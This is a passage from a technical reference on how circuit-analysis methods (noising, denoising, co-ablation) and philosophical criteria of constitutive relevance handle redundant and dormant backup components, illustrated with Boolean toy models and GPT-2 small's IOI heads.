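Model 1 has active redundancy. On the clean prompt, a and b are both 1, and either is enough to make y equal 1. In Model 2, b is a dormant backup. On the clean prompt, a is 1, which keeps b at 0, and a alone makes y equal 1. On the corrupted prompt, every variable in both models is 0. Since y equals x in both models, their inputs and outputs alone can't distinguish them.

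In Model 1, noising a (setting it to 0 in the clean run) leaves b at 1, so y stays at 1. Setting b to 0 likewise leaves a at 1 and y at 1, so noising misses both components. In Model 2, b switches on when x is 1 and a is 0, so setting a to 0 switches b on and y stays at 1. Setting b to 0 changes nothing because b is already 0.

In Model 1, denoising either a or b (setting it to 1 in the corrupted run) makes y equal 1, so this test finds both. In Model 2, the test finds a in the same way but misses b, because b is 0 in both the clean and corrupted runs and patching it changes nothing.

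The table adds the three experiments from matched interlevel experiments (MIE), in Craver and colleagues' on-off form. Inhibition (CR1i) requires y to be off when x is on and the component is off. Stimulation (CR1e) requires y to be on when the experimenter turns the component on, here with x off. Observation (CR2*) requires the component to be on when x and y are on.

| Test | Model 1: a | Model 1: b | Model 2: a | Model 2: b |
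|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noising | Missed | Missed | Missed | Missed |
| Denoising | Found | Found | Found | Missed |
| CR1i (inhibition) | Fails | Fails | Fails | Fails |
| CR1e (stimulation) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Passes, but only at a value b never takes in the intact model |
| CR2* (observation) | Passes | Passes | Passes | Fails |

MIE requires all three experiments to succeed, so it can't establish the relevance of any of these components, even component a in Model 2, which produces the output by itself on every ordinary run. Craver and colleagues accept such gaps, but they remark that removing a kidney would have a visible effect if we "really tax the system". Harder prompts might likewise reveal the effect of removing a redundant attention head, but these Boolean models have no harder inputs.

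### Forcing a dormant part to act

Heimersheim and Nanda recommend using both noising and denoising, which is enough for Model 1. Mueller goes further and recommends injecting high activations into inactive components, even if a clean prompt would not produce them. This reveals b in Model 2, because forcing b to 1 when x is 0 makes y equal 1.

The Matching condition of MIE rules out that result, because b is always 0 on ordinary runs and only a value of 1 reveals it. The condition is meant to exclude artificial states, such as that of an overstimulated neuron, but it also excludes a backup that an experimenter has put into the exact state it enters when the main part fails.

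Simply dropping Matching would admit too many components. Suppose Model 2 had another component c, which is 0 whatever the values of x, a and b, and suppose that y = a OR b OR c. Forcing c to 1 makes y equal 1, so c passes the stimulation test, as b does. It also fails the same tests as b, for the same reasons, even though only b would preserve the behaviour if a failed. Setting a to 0 on the clean prompt reveals this difference, because b then switches on and c stays off.

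### When a backup looks like an idle part

Gong and colleagues prove that a class of measurements can fail to distinguish a backup component from an irrelevant one. The class includes any score computed for one component in the intact model from its activation, the effect of ablating it alone, and the derivative of the output with respect to its activation (how fast the output changes as the activation changes). They construct a model in which a backup and an irrelevant component have identical values for all three.

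The model's logits are

$$z = z_{\text{base}} + \big[q + (1-q)\,b\big]\,w,$$

where w is the contribution that produces the behaviour and $z_{\text{base}}$ is everything else. The variable q is 1 when the main components are present and 0 when someone has removed them. The backup's activation b is 1 in the intact model. So is the activation n of the irrelevant component, which doesn't appear in the formula at all.

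1. In the intact model, q is 1 and the bracket equals 1 + 0 × b, which is 1. Ablating b leaves it at 1, and the derivative with respect to b is 1 − q = 0. Ablating n also changes nothing, and its derivative is also 0.
2. After the main components are gone, q is 0 and the bracket equals b, which is 1. The backup has fully restored the behaviour.
3. Ablating b now reduces the bracket to 0 and the behaviour disappears. Ablating n still has no effect.

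Any score based on the intact records must give b and n the same value, and more data from the same measurements wouldn't distinguish them.

The backup in this proof differs from the one in Model 2. For values of 0 and 1, the expression q + (1 − q)b is the same as q OR b, and both q and b are 1 in the intact model. Gong and colleagues call b dormant because ablating it has no effect, but it is already active, like b in Model 1. Their construction uses only one input, so it doesn't cover denoising, which needs two. Denoising would find the backup if q and b were both 0 on some corrupted prompt.

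The conclusion still holds for Model 2. On the clean prompt, b has the same activation, derivative and ablation effect as a component that is always 0 and has no connection to y, and denoising doesn't distinguish them either. Perfect backups may be rare in practice. For instance, the backup heads in GPT-2 small already contribute a little to the right answer before anyone removes the name movers, and measurements on the intact model could detect that contribution.

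### Interaction effects

When a backup is imperfect, single-component tests give distorted numbers instead of zeros. Vaidyanathan and colleagues derive the size of the distortion. Let $Y_{11}$ be the output of the clean run and $Y_{00}$ the output of the corrupted run. Let $Y_{10}$ be the output when the model runs on the clean prompt with one component at its corrupted value, and $Y_{01}$ the output when it runs on the corrupted prompt with that component at its clean value. Then

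$$\text{noising effect} = Y_{11} - Y_{10}, \qquad \text{denoising effect} = Y_{01} - Y_{00}.$$

Subtracting one from the other gives

$$\text{INT} = Y_{11} - Y_{10} - Y_{01} + Y_{00},$$

so the noising effect is the denoising effect plus INT. This last term is the *interaction*, the amount by which the component's effect depends on what the rest of the model is processing. A negative interaction means that the component matters less when everything else also has the clean input. A positive one means that it matters more, as when two components are useful only together.

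For a in either Boolean model, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −1. This cancels the denoising effect of 1, leaving a noising effect of 0. For b in Model 2, the interaction is 1 − 1 − 0 + 0 = 0. The negative interaction for a is a sign that something else compensates for its loss, but b's scores give no sign that b is responsible.

Interactions are hard to avoid in a transformer because the residual stream carries information around every component. Later layers receive this information together with the component's output and combine the two in ways that don't simply add. Vaidyanathan and colleagues prove that

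$$|\text{INT}| \le \lVert\delta_M\rVert \, \lVert\delta_B\rVert \, \max \lVert\nabla^2 \Psi\rVert.$$

Here $\delta_M$ is the difference between the component's outputs on the two prompts, and $\delta_B$ is the difference in everything that bypasses it. The last factor measures how sharply the response of the rest of the network, Ψ, departs from a straight line. If the response is a straight line, the interaction is zero. It is also zero if $\delta_M$ is zero, which is why b in Model 2 goes undetected.

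The bound casts doubt on the common practice of testing circuit-finding methods on transformers compiled from programs. Vaidyanathan and colleagues examined 129 such transformers and found practically no interaction in 99 of them. A method could therefore do well on these models and still fail on a trained network with backup components.

#### The IOI heads

They then measured each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads on 1,000 pairs of clean and corrupted prompts. Each corrupted prompt kept the clean prompt's template but used three unrelated names, so no name occurred twice. The table gives seven heads' effects on the logit difference, with each head's rank among the 144 in brackets.

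| Head | Class | Denoising effect | Noising effect | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9 | Name mover | 2.58 (1) | 0.29 (12) | −2.28 |
| 9.6 | Name mover | 1.09 (2) | −0.47 (142) | −1.56 |
| 10.10 | Backup name mover | 0.48 (4) | 0.11 (20) | −0.37 |
| 9.0 | Backup name mover | 0.08 (12) | −0.02 (128) | −0.10 |
| 8.6 | S-inhibition head | −0.02 (133) | 1.21 (1) | +1.24 |
| 5.5 | Induction head | 0.02 (19) | 1.08 (2) | +1.06 |
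| 4.11 | Previous token head | 0.00 (62) | 0.45 (7) | +0.45 |

Head 9.9 behaves as expected from the earlier application of MIE. Putting its clean output into a corrupted run has a large effect, and ablating it has a small but reliable one. Noising gives a misleading result for head 9.6, ranking it among the most harmful heads in the model even though it has the second-largest denoising effect of any head.

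A negative interaction doesn't necessarily mean that a head is a backup. Ablating negative name mover 10.7 in the intact model raises the logit difference by 1.25, but ablating it after the three name movers are gone lowers the logit difference by 0.27. This change of 1.52 is much larger than the change for any backup head. The interaction is symmetric, so ablating the name movers would do 1.52 more damage if 10.7 were already missing. Much of the name movers' effect is therefore hidden because 10.7 stops suppressing the logit difference when they are ablated, not because another head takes over their work.

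### Why the obvious corrections fail

Ranking components by denoising instead, to avoid the distortion that interactions cause in noising, would recover the IOI circuit's name movers but lose most of the heads that detect the repeated name. All nine of the duplicate token, induction and previous token heads rank in the top 26 under noising, but only head 5.5 does under denoising, in 19th place. The corrupted prompt contains no repetition, so restoring one of these heads gives the rest of the chain almost no information it can use. Almost all of the heads' effect comes from their interaction with other heads.

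Another possible correction is to make the two prompts more alike, which reduces $\delta_M$ and $\delta_B$ and hence the interaction. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues made the corrupted prompts by swapping the two names, noising and denoising ranked the heads in nearly the same order, with a rank correlation of 0.92 (1 means identical orders). With three unrelated names, the correlation was 0.51, and in the larger GPT-2 medium it was 0.15. But with swapped names, noising no longer placed any of the four induction heads in the top 26, because these heads respond to a repeated name and both prompts contain one.

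A negative interaction is a poor guide to which heads compensate for missing name movers, although Vaidyanathan and colleagues recommend the interaction as a diagnostic and its sign largely follows the classes in the circuit. The four backup heads that most resemble name movers (9.0, 10.1, 10.6 and 10.10) all have negative interactions, but for three of them the noising effect barely changes when the name movers are gone. Only the fourth, 10.6, becomes more important, by 0.10. Head 11.2 has an interaction of almost exactly zero, yet it changes the most, from hurting the right answer by 0.36 to helping it by 0.24. Head 10.2 has the next largest change, rising from 0.05 to 0.31.

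These two heads also have the steepest slopes of the listed backup heads in Ahmad and colleagues' dose experiments, which makes the finding more credible. The finding suggests that "backup name mover" covers at least two kinds of head. Wang and colleagues chose the eight heads by the size of their effects *after* the ablation, so a head that had been contributing steadily could qualify.

Removing components in pairs can reveal redundancy that single removals miss. In both Boolean models, setting a and b to 0 together turns y off, although setting either one to 0 alone does not. But GPT-2 small has 10,296 pairs of heads to test, and pairs are not always enough. If three heads are each sufficient for the behaviour, removing any two leaves it intact, and the researcher would have to search 487,344 sets of three.

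Larger sets of components also interact. In the same experiments, ablating the 26 heads of the IOI circuit lowered the logit difference by 4.75, but ablating all 144 heads lowered it by only 3.68. The 118 heads outside the circuit add 1.44 to the logit difference when the circuit is intact, but subtract 1.08 when it is ablated.

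## Can a refined interventionist criterion admit redundant and backup parts?

Craver and colleagues concede that matched interlevel experiments (MIE) often fail when parts are redundant. In their example, each of a person's two kidneys can regulate plasma osmolality (the concentration of dissolved particles in the blood) on its own, and normally both work at once. If a surgeon removes one, the other compensates and osmolality stays the same, so the inhibition experiment shows no effect. Craver and colleagues still count both kidneys as components, because on their view a part is relevant if it lies causally between input and output, and experiments are only one way of finding that out.

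The order in which parts act and the physical connections between them can also be evidence of which parts belong to a mechanism. This evidence helps less with a transformer than with a body. Every earlier layer of a transformer can influence every later one, so the connections rule out very little.

Other definitions deal with redundancy directly, but they differ on dormant backups because some depend on what a part could do and others on what it did. These definitions weren't developed with neural networks in mind, so the applications below to GPT-2 small and to the two Boolean models are this reference's own. In Model 1, a and b both switch on, and either alone is enough for the behaviour. In Model 2, b stays off unless a fails.

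### Blocking the other paths

Woodward's 2003 book includes a test for what he calls contributing causes. To find out whether an input x influences an output y through a particular component, a researcher holds everything on the other paths fixed, changes x, and checks whether y changes. If v stands for the values of the blocked components, the path through the component passes when

$$y(x = 1, v) \neq y(x = 0, v) \quad \text{for at least one choice of } v.$$

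Baumgartner and Casini recommend this test over MIE. In their version, each blocked component keeps the value it would have had if no one had changed the input. They say the test easily handles the kidneys, because if a researcher suppresses one kidney and disturbs the blood's concentration, the other kidney's response becomes visible. They add that in ideal conditions, passing the test is necessary and sufficient for being a constituent, if "between" means that a causal process runs through the part. The researcher has to know which paths exist, intervene on one thing at a time and keep the background stable.

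In Model 1, the test starts on the corrupted prompt, where every variable is 0. If b is held at 0 and x is switched to 1, a becomes 1 and so does y, so a passes. By the same reasoning, b passes too. In Model 2, if a is held at 0 and x is switched to 1, b becomes 1 and so does y. The backup, b, therefore passes even though it is 0 on every ordinary run.

The test also excludes the idle component c, which would turn y on if forced to 1 but stays at 0 whatever the input. Component c fails because changing x never changes it, whereas b and c had the same results under MIE.

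Denoising is close to this test but misses b, because it uses b's value from a clean run in which a was keeping b off. The path test lets b compute its own value while a is off.

For a backup name mover such as head 11.2, the researcher would fix the other late heads at their outputs from a corrupted sentence and let 11.2 respond to the original one. The researcher would also have to block the direct connections that bypass 11.2, because the residual stream carries the sentence around every head. Vaidyanathan and colleagues' measurements come close to this experiment. Once the three name movers are removed, heads 11.2 and 10.2 both contribute to the right answer, so both would probably meet the criterion.

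But nearly every other head would probably pass too. If the other 143 heads can each be held at a clean or a corrupted value, there are 2<sup>143</sup> ways to block them, and a head passes if just one of them lets some of its influence through. In physiology the hard part is knowing which paths exist, whereas in a transformer the paths are known but there are far too many, and the test sets no minimum for how much influence a path has to carry.

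### A counterexample to MIE

Baumgartner and Casini also use the path test to show that MIE can admit a part that contributes nothing to the phenomenon. Their example has an input x, an output y, two components (labelled f and w here) and a background condition with three settings. w always copies x. The setting determines how f behaves and what y responds to.

| Setting | f is on | y is on | MIE experiment that succeeds |
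|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | always | when w and f are both on | Inhibition: with x on, forcing f off turns y off |
| 2 | never | when f is on | Stimulation: forcing f on turns y on |
| 3 | when x is on | when w is on | Observation: with x on, f and y are both on |

Each experiment succeeds in one setting. Matching also holds, because f has the same "on" value in all three, so MIE counts f as a constituent. But the input never influences the output through f, since x controls f only in setting 3, and f affects y only in settings 1 and 2. The path test correctly excludes f, because with w held fixed, changing x makes no difference to y in any setting. It counts w as a constituent, because with f held fixed, x still affects y through w in setting 3.

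MIE could avoid the counterexample by requiring all the experiments to succeed in the same setting. In setting 1, stimulating f without the input fails because y also needs w. In setting 2, f is already off, so it can't be inhibited. In setting 3, inhibiting f has no effect. Craver and colleagues' conditions don't include this requirement.

Circuit analysis seems open to the same mistake because researchers average their results over many prompts. The sentence template or the choice of names could serve as the background setting. An attention head might then look necessary on some prompts and sufficient on others without ever carrying information from the input to the answer.

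How serious this is depends on where the substitute activations come from. Suppose a researcher patches f using a clean and a corrupted prompt from the same setting. In settings 1 and 2, f has the same value on both prompts, so the patch changes nothing. In setting 3, the patch changes f, but this has no effect on y. Noising and denoising therefore both correctly leave f out of the mechanism, however many prompts the researcher averages over. If the substitute can come from a different setting, a value from setting 2 will switch f off in setting 1 and destroy the behaviour there, as will zero ablation.

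Wang and colleagues computed average activations separately for each template, which protects their analysis of the IOI circuit if the template is the background condition that matters. It protects less against conditions that vary within a template, such as how common the names are. This risk is real, since Rushing and Nanda found that the neurons that compensate for a missing head differ from one token to the next. A researcher can guard against it by running every test on the same matched pairs of sentences and checking each pair's results before averaging.

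### What caused the answer on one run

The path test establishes that a component can carry the behaviour in some circumstances, but not that it did so on any particular run. Theories of *actual causation* deal with particular runs.

In 2001, the philosopher Christopher Hitchcock proposed a simple version based on what he called active routes. A route from x to y through a component is active on a run if changing x would change y while everything off the route keeps the value it *actually* had. (Baumgartner and Casini use the term more loosely and ask whether a route can be active in some context.) In the clean run of Model 2, if b is held at its actual value of 0, switching x off turns a off, which turns y off, so the route through a is active. If a is held at 1, y stays on whether x is on or off, so the direct route through b is inactive.

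This result for a is better than the one from ablation, which activated the backup and left y unchanged. But strict active routes give the wrong answer for Model 1. Holding b at 1 keeps y on, so the route through a is inactive, and holding a at 1 makes the route through b inactive in the same way. The criterion therefore implies that neither component contributed to the output, even though they produced it together.

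The computer scientist Joseph Halpern, building on work with Judea Pearl, avoids this by allowing a cause to be a set of variables. Dyrkolbotn states Halpern's latest definition as three conditions. A set X is a cause of an outcome on a given run if

- AC1: the outcome occurs on that run;
- AC2: some other values of X would have prevented it, while a chosen set of other variables (possibly none) stays at its actual values;
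- AC3: no smaller set taken from X meets the first two conditions.

A single component counts as a contributor if it belongs to at least one such set.

On the clean run of Model 1, changing a alone or b alone doesn't turn y off, but changing both does. The pair {a, b} is therefore a cause, and both components contributed. In Model 2, setting a to 0 while holding b at its actual value of 0 turns y off, so a is a cause by itself. Changing b to 1 doesn't turn y off, and the pair {a, b} fails AC3 because a is enough alone, so the dormant backup b did not contribute. In a run where a is ablated, however, b is on and is a cause of y.

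Gong and colleagues applied a version of AC2 to GPT-2 small by removing the name movers while holding the backup heads at their normal outputs. Suppose the outcome is that the right name leads by at least 1.8, and treat their averages as if they came from a single sentence. The normal lead is 2.57. Removing only the name movers leaves a lead of 2.29, still above 1.8, so by an ordinary ablation test they weren't needed. When the backup heads are also held at their normal outputs, the lead falls to about 1.72, below the threshold, so the name movers, or some of them, caused the outcome.

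### Capacity and actual contribution

The path test and Halpern's definition both admit the two components of Model 1, but they differ on whether to admit the dormant b in Model 2. They differ because the path test identifies what can produce the behaviour, while Halpern's definition identifies what did produce it on a given run, so the disagreement isn't a technical flaw in either. The kidney example doesn't show this difference because both kidneys work all the time.

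Which of the two matters depends on why someone wants the circuit. An explanation that included a head doing nothing would mislead an engineer who wants to know why GPT-2 small answered "Mary" on one sentence. An auditor who wants to disable the behaviour needs every head that could take over. Circuit researchers usually want to explain what a model does across a class of prompts, and that goal could call for either. Even if they require only that a component contribute on some ordinary run, b doesn't qualify, because it never contributes on one.

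Unlike b, real backup heads contribute a little even before anyone removes the name movers. Halpern's definition handles such small contributions erratically, as Dyrkolbotn shows with his poisoning case. When Jane gives Bob half a lethal dose and Julie gives a whole one, Jane isn't a cause of his death if Julie could have given nothing. If Julie is replaced by Mary and Mia, who each give 99% of a lethal dose, saving Bob requires changing what two of the three people did, and any two will do. Jane is therefore part of a cause, although her share of the poison is smaller than before.

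A backup head that normally contributes little could become a cause in the same way if one name mover's work were split between two. Dyrkolbotn prefers to count anything that contributes as a cause. That would avoid the anomaly, but it could admit many heads in GPT-2 small.

The verdict also depends on which variables the researcher includes in the model. In the case of Suzy, whose rock breaks the bottle, and Billy, whose rock arrives too late, Halpern's definition excludes Billy only if the model has a variable for whether his rock hit the bottle. The researcher can then hold that variable at "no hit", take away Suzy's throw, and find the bottle intact. If the model includes only who threw, both throws count as causes. Dyrkolbotn concludes that we should treat a potential cause as a real one unless some variable that isn't a cause shows what blocked it.

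So in a network, describing a backup head only as "intact" or "ablated" makes it look as if it works alongside the name movers. Variables for its attention and output could show that it doesn't. Gong and colleagues' formula for a backup has no such variables, so under Halpern's definition the backup they call dormant is a cause even on the ordinary run.

Dyrkolbotn also objects that the proof of Billy's innocence uses an impossible situation. Billy never misses in this model, so his rock can't fail to hit a bottle that Suzy has left standing. Freezing the backup heads while the name movers are removed is similarly artificial. Each head's output is normal, but GPT-2 small would never produce that combination by itself.

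### Constituents as INUS conditions

The philosopher J. L. Mackie observed that what we call a cause is often an *insufficient* but *necessary* part of a condition that is itself *unnecessary* but *sufficient* for the effect (INUS, from the initials). For example, a short circuit can't burn a house down without oxygen and something flammable. The three together are sufficient, and the short circuit is a necessary part of that combination, but a house can also burn down in other ways.

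Mark Couch and Jens Harbecke apply this to constitution. Craver and colleagues summarise the proposal as the claim that a mechanism's components are insufficient but necessary parts of collections that are jointly sufficient for the phenomenon. They find the idea appealing and think it may help with redundancy, because different collections can each be sufficient. They add that it still needs to be connected with their own account, which concerns particular events and not types of mechanism.

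To run this on the Boolean models, let A and B be 1 when the corresponding component is intact and 0 when someone has ablated it. Both models then reduce to

$$y = x \text{ AND } (A \text{ OR } B).$$

The input is sufficient for y when combined with either an intact a or an intact b. An intact b can't produce y without the input, and the input can't produce y if neither component is intact, so b is a necessary part of {x, B}. That combination is unnecessary, because {x, A} is also sufficient. Both components therefore qualify in both models. An idle component never qualifies, because any sufficient combination that includes it remains sufficient without it.

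Under INUS, then, capacity is enough for a part to count. The criterion admits the dormant backup without forcing it into an artificial state, because the only interventions are removals. However, the formula is the same for both models, so this version can't distinguish two parts that work together from a pair in which one becomes active only when the other fails.

The result also depends on including damaged runs. In the intact Model 2, b is never on, so no regularity links its activity to y. In the intact Model 1, a and b always switch on together, so observation alone can't separate them. Harbecke has since added a requirement of "independent instantiability" to his theory, and ablation is the obvious way to make components in a network occur independently.

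To test a backup name mover, the researcher would look for a set of heads that produces the right answer with the backup and fails without it. The search is long, and its outcome depends on how large a lead the right answer must have to count. A weak backup may be unnecessary in every set if the required lead is small, but necessary in some set if it is larger.

### No De-Coupling

Baumgartner and Casini's own theory, No De-Coupling (NDC), starts from the argument that defeated mutual manipulability. No one can change a whole without changing at least one of its parts, so anything that causes a change in the phenomenon also causes a change in some constituent. Craver treated this as a problem to get around, but Baumgartner and Casini use it to define constitution.

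Let Ψ be the phenomenon and Φ a set of candidate parts. A part is constitutively relevant to Ψ if and only if it belongs to some set Φ, within a larger set of variables V that also contains Ψ, that meets four conditions:

- **Parthood.** Whenever the activities in Φ occur together, they are a spatiotemporal part of an occurrence of Ψ.
- **Coupling.** Anything in V that causes Ψ also causes at least one member of Φ, which makes it a common cause of both.
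- **Minimality.** No member can be dropped from Φ without breaking the coupling.
- **No De-Coupling.** The coupling survives however many further variables researchers add to V.

Baumgartner and Casini, in *An Abductive Theory of Constitution* (2017), illustrate this with a moving car. Its engine, transmission and wheels are constituents of its movement. The air conditioning also starts when the engine does, and a crash that stops the car may warp the ashtray, so the air conditioning and ashtray share causes with the movement. Minimality removes them, because anything that changes the movement also changes the engine or another working part.

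They call the theory abductive because it rests on an inference to the best explanation. A purely causal model could reproduce all the correlations between a phenomenon and its parts by giving them common causes. But constitution would explain why nobody ever finds a cause that changes the phenomenon without changing any of its parts, and a purely causal model wouldn't.

Unlike MIE, NDC gives a necessary and sufficient condition, so it can exclude parts as well as admit them. Baumgartner and Casini say that both kidneys are constituents of osmolality regulation, since each belongs to some minimal set, though possibly not to the same one. Similarly, both components in Model 1 are constituents whether or not we count ablating a as a cause of the network's task performance, Ψ. Ablating a alone doesn't change Ψ. If we therefore don't count it as a cause, everything that does change Ψ, such as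 the input, changes both components, so {a} and {b} each satisfy the conditions separately. If we do count it, because it would change Ψ with b gone, neither component is enough alone and the minimal set is {a, b}.

Model 2 is harder. In the undamaged network, every cause of Ψ changes a, so {a} meets the conditions and b is superfluous. But if a has been ablated, switching the input changes Ψ and b while a stays at 0, so Ψ is no longer coupled to {a}. Only {a, b} then meets the conditions. Baumgartner and Casini call for "maximally diverse manipulations in maximally diverse background conditions", so by their standard the dormant backup b is a constituent. By the same reasoning, head 11.2 is also a constituent if changing it alters the answer once the name movers are removed.

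That standard may be too permissive. Forcing the idle component c to 1 also turns y on, without changing a or b. If this counts as a cause of Ψ, c has to join the set. NDC needs either a limit on artificial states, like Matching, or a definition of the phenomenon that excludes cases where y turns on without the input.

| Criterion | Model 1: a and b | Model 2: a | Model 2: b (dormant) | Idle c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
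| Path test | In | In | In | Out |
| Active route, clean run | Out | In | Out | Out |
| Actual cause, clean run | In | In | Out | Out |
| INUS, damaged runs included | In | In | In | Out |
| NDC, diverse manipulations | In | In | In | In, if forcing it on counts |

### Objections to No De-Coupling

Minimality seems to exclude too much when parts work in a chain. In the IOI circuit, the S-inhibition heads influence the answer through the later heads they steer, so anything that changes the answer by way of an S-inhibition head also changes a later head. A set containing everything that writes directly to the logits is therefore already coupled to the answer, and the S-inhibition heads seem superfluous, like the car's air conditioning. No other minimal set would include them, because a researcher can change the answer by altering a later head alone.

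Baumgartner and Casini could reply that the phenomenon is the whole process, not just its output. They presumably think of the car this way, since they count the engine as a constituent even though the wheels come after it. But circuit researchers define a behaviour by its inputs and outputs, and under that definition the problem remains.

In a related criticism quoted by Kistler, Krickel objects that theories relying on common causes represent the phenomenon by a single variable, although mechanisms take time and change as they run. She later proposed a different criterion with Baumgartner and Casini, under which a part is a constituent if some possible intervention changes it and the phenomenon simultaneously, while directly causing at most one change at each lower level.

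Kistler objects that this works at best for the first step of a mechanism with no parallel parts. When someone touches a roundworm hard, several sensory neurons respond at once, so the touch directly causes many changes at the same level. The heads in a transformer layer also work in parallel. The criterion doesn't help with redundancy either. An intervention on a alone in Model 1 satisfies the "at most one change" condition but doesn't change the phenomenon.

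Parthood raises a different difficulty. Baumgartner and Casini use a thin notion on which x is part of y if the region of space and time that x occupies lies within y's region. They leave the deeper questions about parts and wholes to metaphysicians, as most writers on mechanisms do. Kistler thinks the parts of a mechanism aren't parts in the sense that logicians study. For instance, the atoms of a molecule could all exist without forming the molecule if no bonds held them together. In GPT-2 small, the thin notion rules out almost nothing, since every head runs during the same computation and therefore counts as a part. Which heads belong to the mechanism then depends on the other conditions.

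Woodward objects to the phrase "common cause" because he thinks the two effects of a common cause must be independently fixable, and no one can fix a phenomenon independently of all its parts. Baumgartner and Casini answer that the label doesn't matter. A reader who shares Woodward's view can say "two-path cause" instead without changing the argument.

It is also unclear whether scientists reason in this way. Baumgartner and Casini left that question open in 2017, and Şerban and Holm took it up in *Constitutive Relevance in Interlevel Experiments*. They examined research on memory and long-term potentiation, a lasting change in the connections between neurons that may help the brain store information. Researchers record from the hippocampus while an animal learns, and they also use drugs or saturate hippocampal synapses to see how the animal's behaviour changes. Craver had cited such work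 in support of mutual manipulability, but Şerban and Holm argue that NDC describes it better. Their argument supports NDC as an account of how neuroscientists interpret experiments on different levels, but it doesn't show whether NDC classifies backups correctly.

The most practical objection is that No De-Coupling requires the coupling to survive every expansion of the variable set, and no one can test them all. Baumgartner and Casini accept this. They say that no single experiment could establish constitution, even in ideal conditions, and that no general rule determines when researchers have tested enough. How much testing is enough depends on how many variables the researchers started with, what kind of mechanism they are studying and what they already know about it.

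They reply that the same is true of showing that one thing does *not* cause another, which also requires ruling out every possible intervention. Scientists accept such conclusions after serious attempts to refute them have failed. On this view, a theory can state clearly what constitution is even if the evidence for it is never final.

A trained network makes part of this task easier because the list of components is finite and known, though the list of possible inputs is not. Excluding a part is harder still, since a head that drops out of one coupled set may belong to another. A researcher has to search for such a set and find none, and in GPT-2 small any given head is in 2<sup>143</sup> possible sets of heads.

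## Do tests that remove several components together find the right ones?

No one can test 2<sup>143</sup> sets of heads, so researchers looking for redundant components have to choose a few informative combinations. One recent method noises and denoises every connection and compares the results. Another removes a known part of the circuit and looks for components that then become more important. Both find components that ordinary ablation misses, but showing that these are the right ones is harder.

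### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, classify connections by how a component combines the signals it receives. An AND gate needs all of its signals, an OR gate needs only one, and an ADDER gate sums them. They built each gate into a tiny transformer with two heads. Each head writes 1 when intact and 0 when ablated, except that one head in the ADDER gate writes 1.5. If s is the sum of what the heads write, the gates compute

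$$\text{AND: } \max(0, s-1), \qquad \text{OR: } 1-\max(0, 1-s), \qquad \text{ADDER: } \max(0, s).$$

| Gate | Both heads intact | One head intact | Neither intact | Noising finds both? | Denoising finds both? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | Yes | No |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 0 | No | Yes |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1 or 1.5 | 0 | Yes | Yes |

Noising starts with both heads intact and removes one, which changes the output of the AND and ADDER gates but not the OR gate. Denoising starts with both removed and restores one, which changes the output of the OR and ADDER gates but not the AND gate.

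Most circuit-finding algorithms use noising, and which edges of an OR gate they find depends on how they search. ACDC permanently deletes unimportant edges. Once it has deleted one edge of an OR gate, the other becomes essential, so it keeps whichever edge it examines last. EAP estimates the effect of each edge with all the others in place, so it finds neither. Edge pruning, which learns by optimisation which edges to keep, also keeps only one, because adding the second would make the circuit larger without making it more faithful.

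Chen and colleagues therefore run each algorithm in both directions. Edges that only noising finds belong to AND gates, edges that only denoising finds belong to OR gates, and edges that both find belong to ADDER gates. This takes about twice as much computation, far less than testing combinations of edges. But the labels are reliable only if the two searches are equally strict. If denoising keeps many more edges than noising, only denoising will find some weak ADDER edges, and they will be mislabeled as OR edges. The researchers deal with this by making the circuits from the two searches the same size.

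Applied to IOI with ACDC, the procedure produced OR gates that mostly joined heads of the same class, such as several induction heads feeding one S-inhibition head. The AND gates mostly joined heads of different classes, such as the S-inhibition and induction heads that a name mover needs.

To measure completeness, they removed the whole circuit from the model and tested how badly the model then did the task. If a circuit is complete, the rest of the model should not be able to do the task without it. They tested circuits of 100 to 5,000 edges on IOI and two other tasks. At the same size, removing a circuit found with both noising and denoising hurt performance more than removing one found with noising alone, and the difference was largest for EAP.

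The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. With edge pruning on IOI, two 1,000-edge circuits found by noising alone differed in about 90 more edges than two combined circuits did. This makes sense if noising keeps an arbitrary edge from each OR gate. But with ACDC and edge pruning, the combined circuits were about as faithful as the others, and Chen and colleagues concede that this makes it hard to show that the combined circuits are better.

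Their newer measure of completeness differs from the one Wang and colleagues defined for the IOI circuit, under which every complete circuit is also faithful. Removing a single edge of an AND gate breaks the gate, so a circuit containing only that edge would count as complete under the newer measure, even though it could not do the task by itself.

The three gates also leave out dormant backups, because none of them represents one component switching another off. Chen and colleagues nevertheless say any circuit can be broken down into these gates. In Model 2, where b stays off unless a fails, neither noising nor denoising finds b, so combining them doesn't help.

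### Conditional co-ablation

To find a dormant backup, a researcher has to remove the part it backs up. Gong and colleagues based conditional co-ablation (CoAx) on this idea. The researcher supplies a "primary set" S, such as the three name movers, and CoAx scores every other head u in four steps.

1. Run the intact model and record its logits, $z_0$.
2. Ablate u alone. The effect of u in the intact model is $\delta_u = z_0 - z_{u}$.
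3. Ablate the whole primary set and record the new logits, $z_S$.
4. Ablate u as well. The effect of u in the damaged model is $\delta_{u|S} = z_S - z_{S \cup u}$.

The score is the growth in the size of the effect,

$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}(\delta_{u|S}) - \mathcal{E}(\delta_u).$$

Each effect is a list of changes, one for every token in the vocabulary. Its size is the variance of these changes, weighted by the intact model's probabilities $p_i$ and averaged over prompts:

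$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_i p_i\,(v_i - \bar v)^2\Big], \qquad \bar v = \sum_i p_i v_i.$$

Suppose there are only two tokens, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. An ablation that lowers only the first logit by 1 has a size of 0.09. One that lowers both logits by 1 has a size of 0, which is correct because it leaves the probabilities unchanged. Calculating the size doesn't require knowing which answer is right.

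In both Boolean models, if S contains only a, ablating b has no effect while a is present but turns the behaviour off once a is removed, so b gets a positive score. The idle component c gets zero because removing it never has an effect. The method only removes components, so it never forces c into the artificial state in which c turns the output on.

#### What the score adds up

Gong and colleagues prove that the change in a head's effect is a sum of interactions. The interaction of a pair is the effect of removing both components minus the effects of removing each alone. The interaction of a larger set is whatever part of its joint effect the smaller sets inside it don't account for. Writing $I_T$ for the interaction of a set T,

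$$\delta_{u|S} - \delta_u = \sum_{\varnothing \neq R \subseteq S} I_{R \cup \{u\}}.$$

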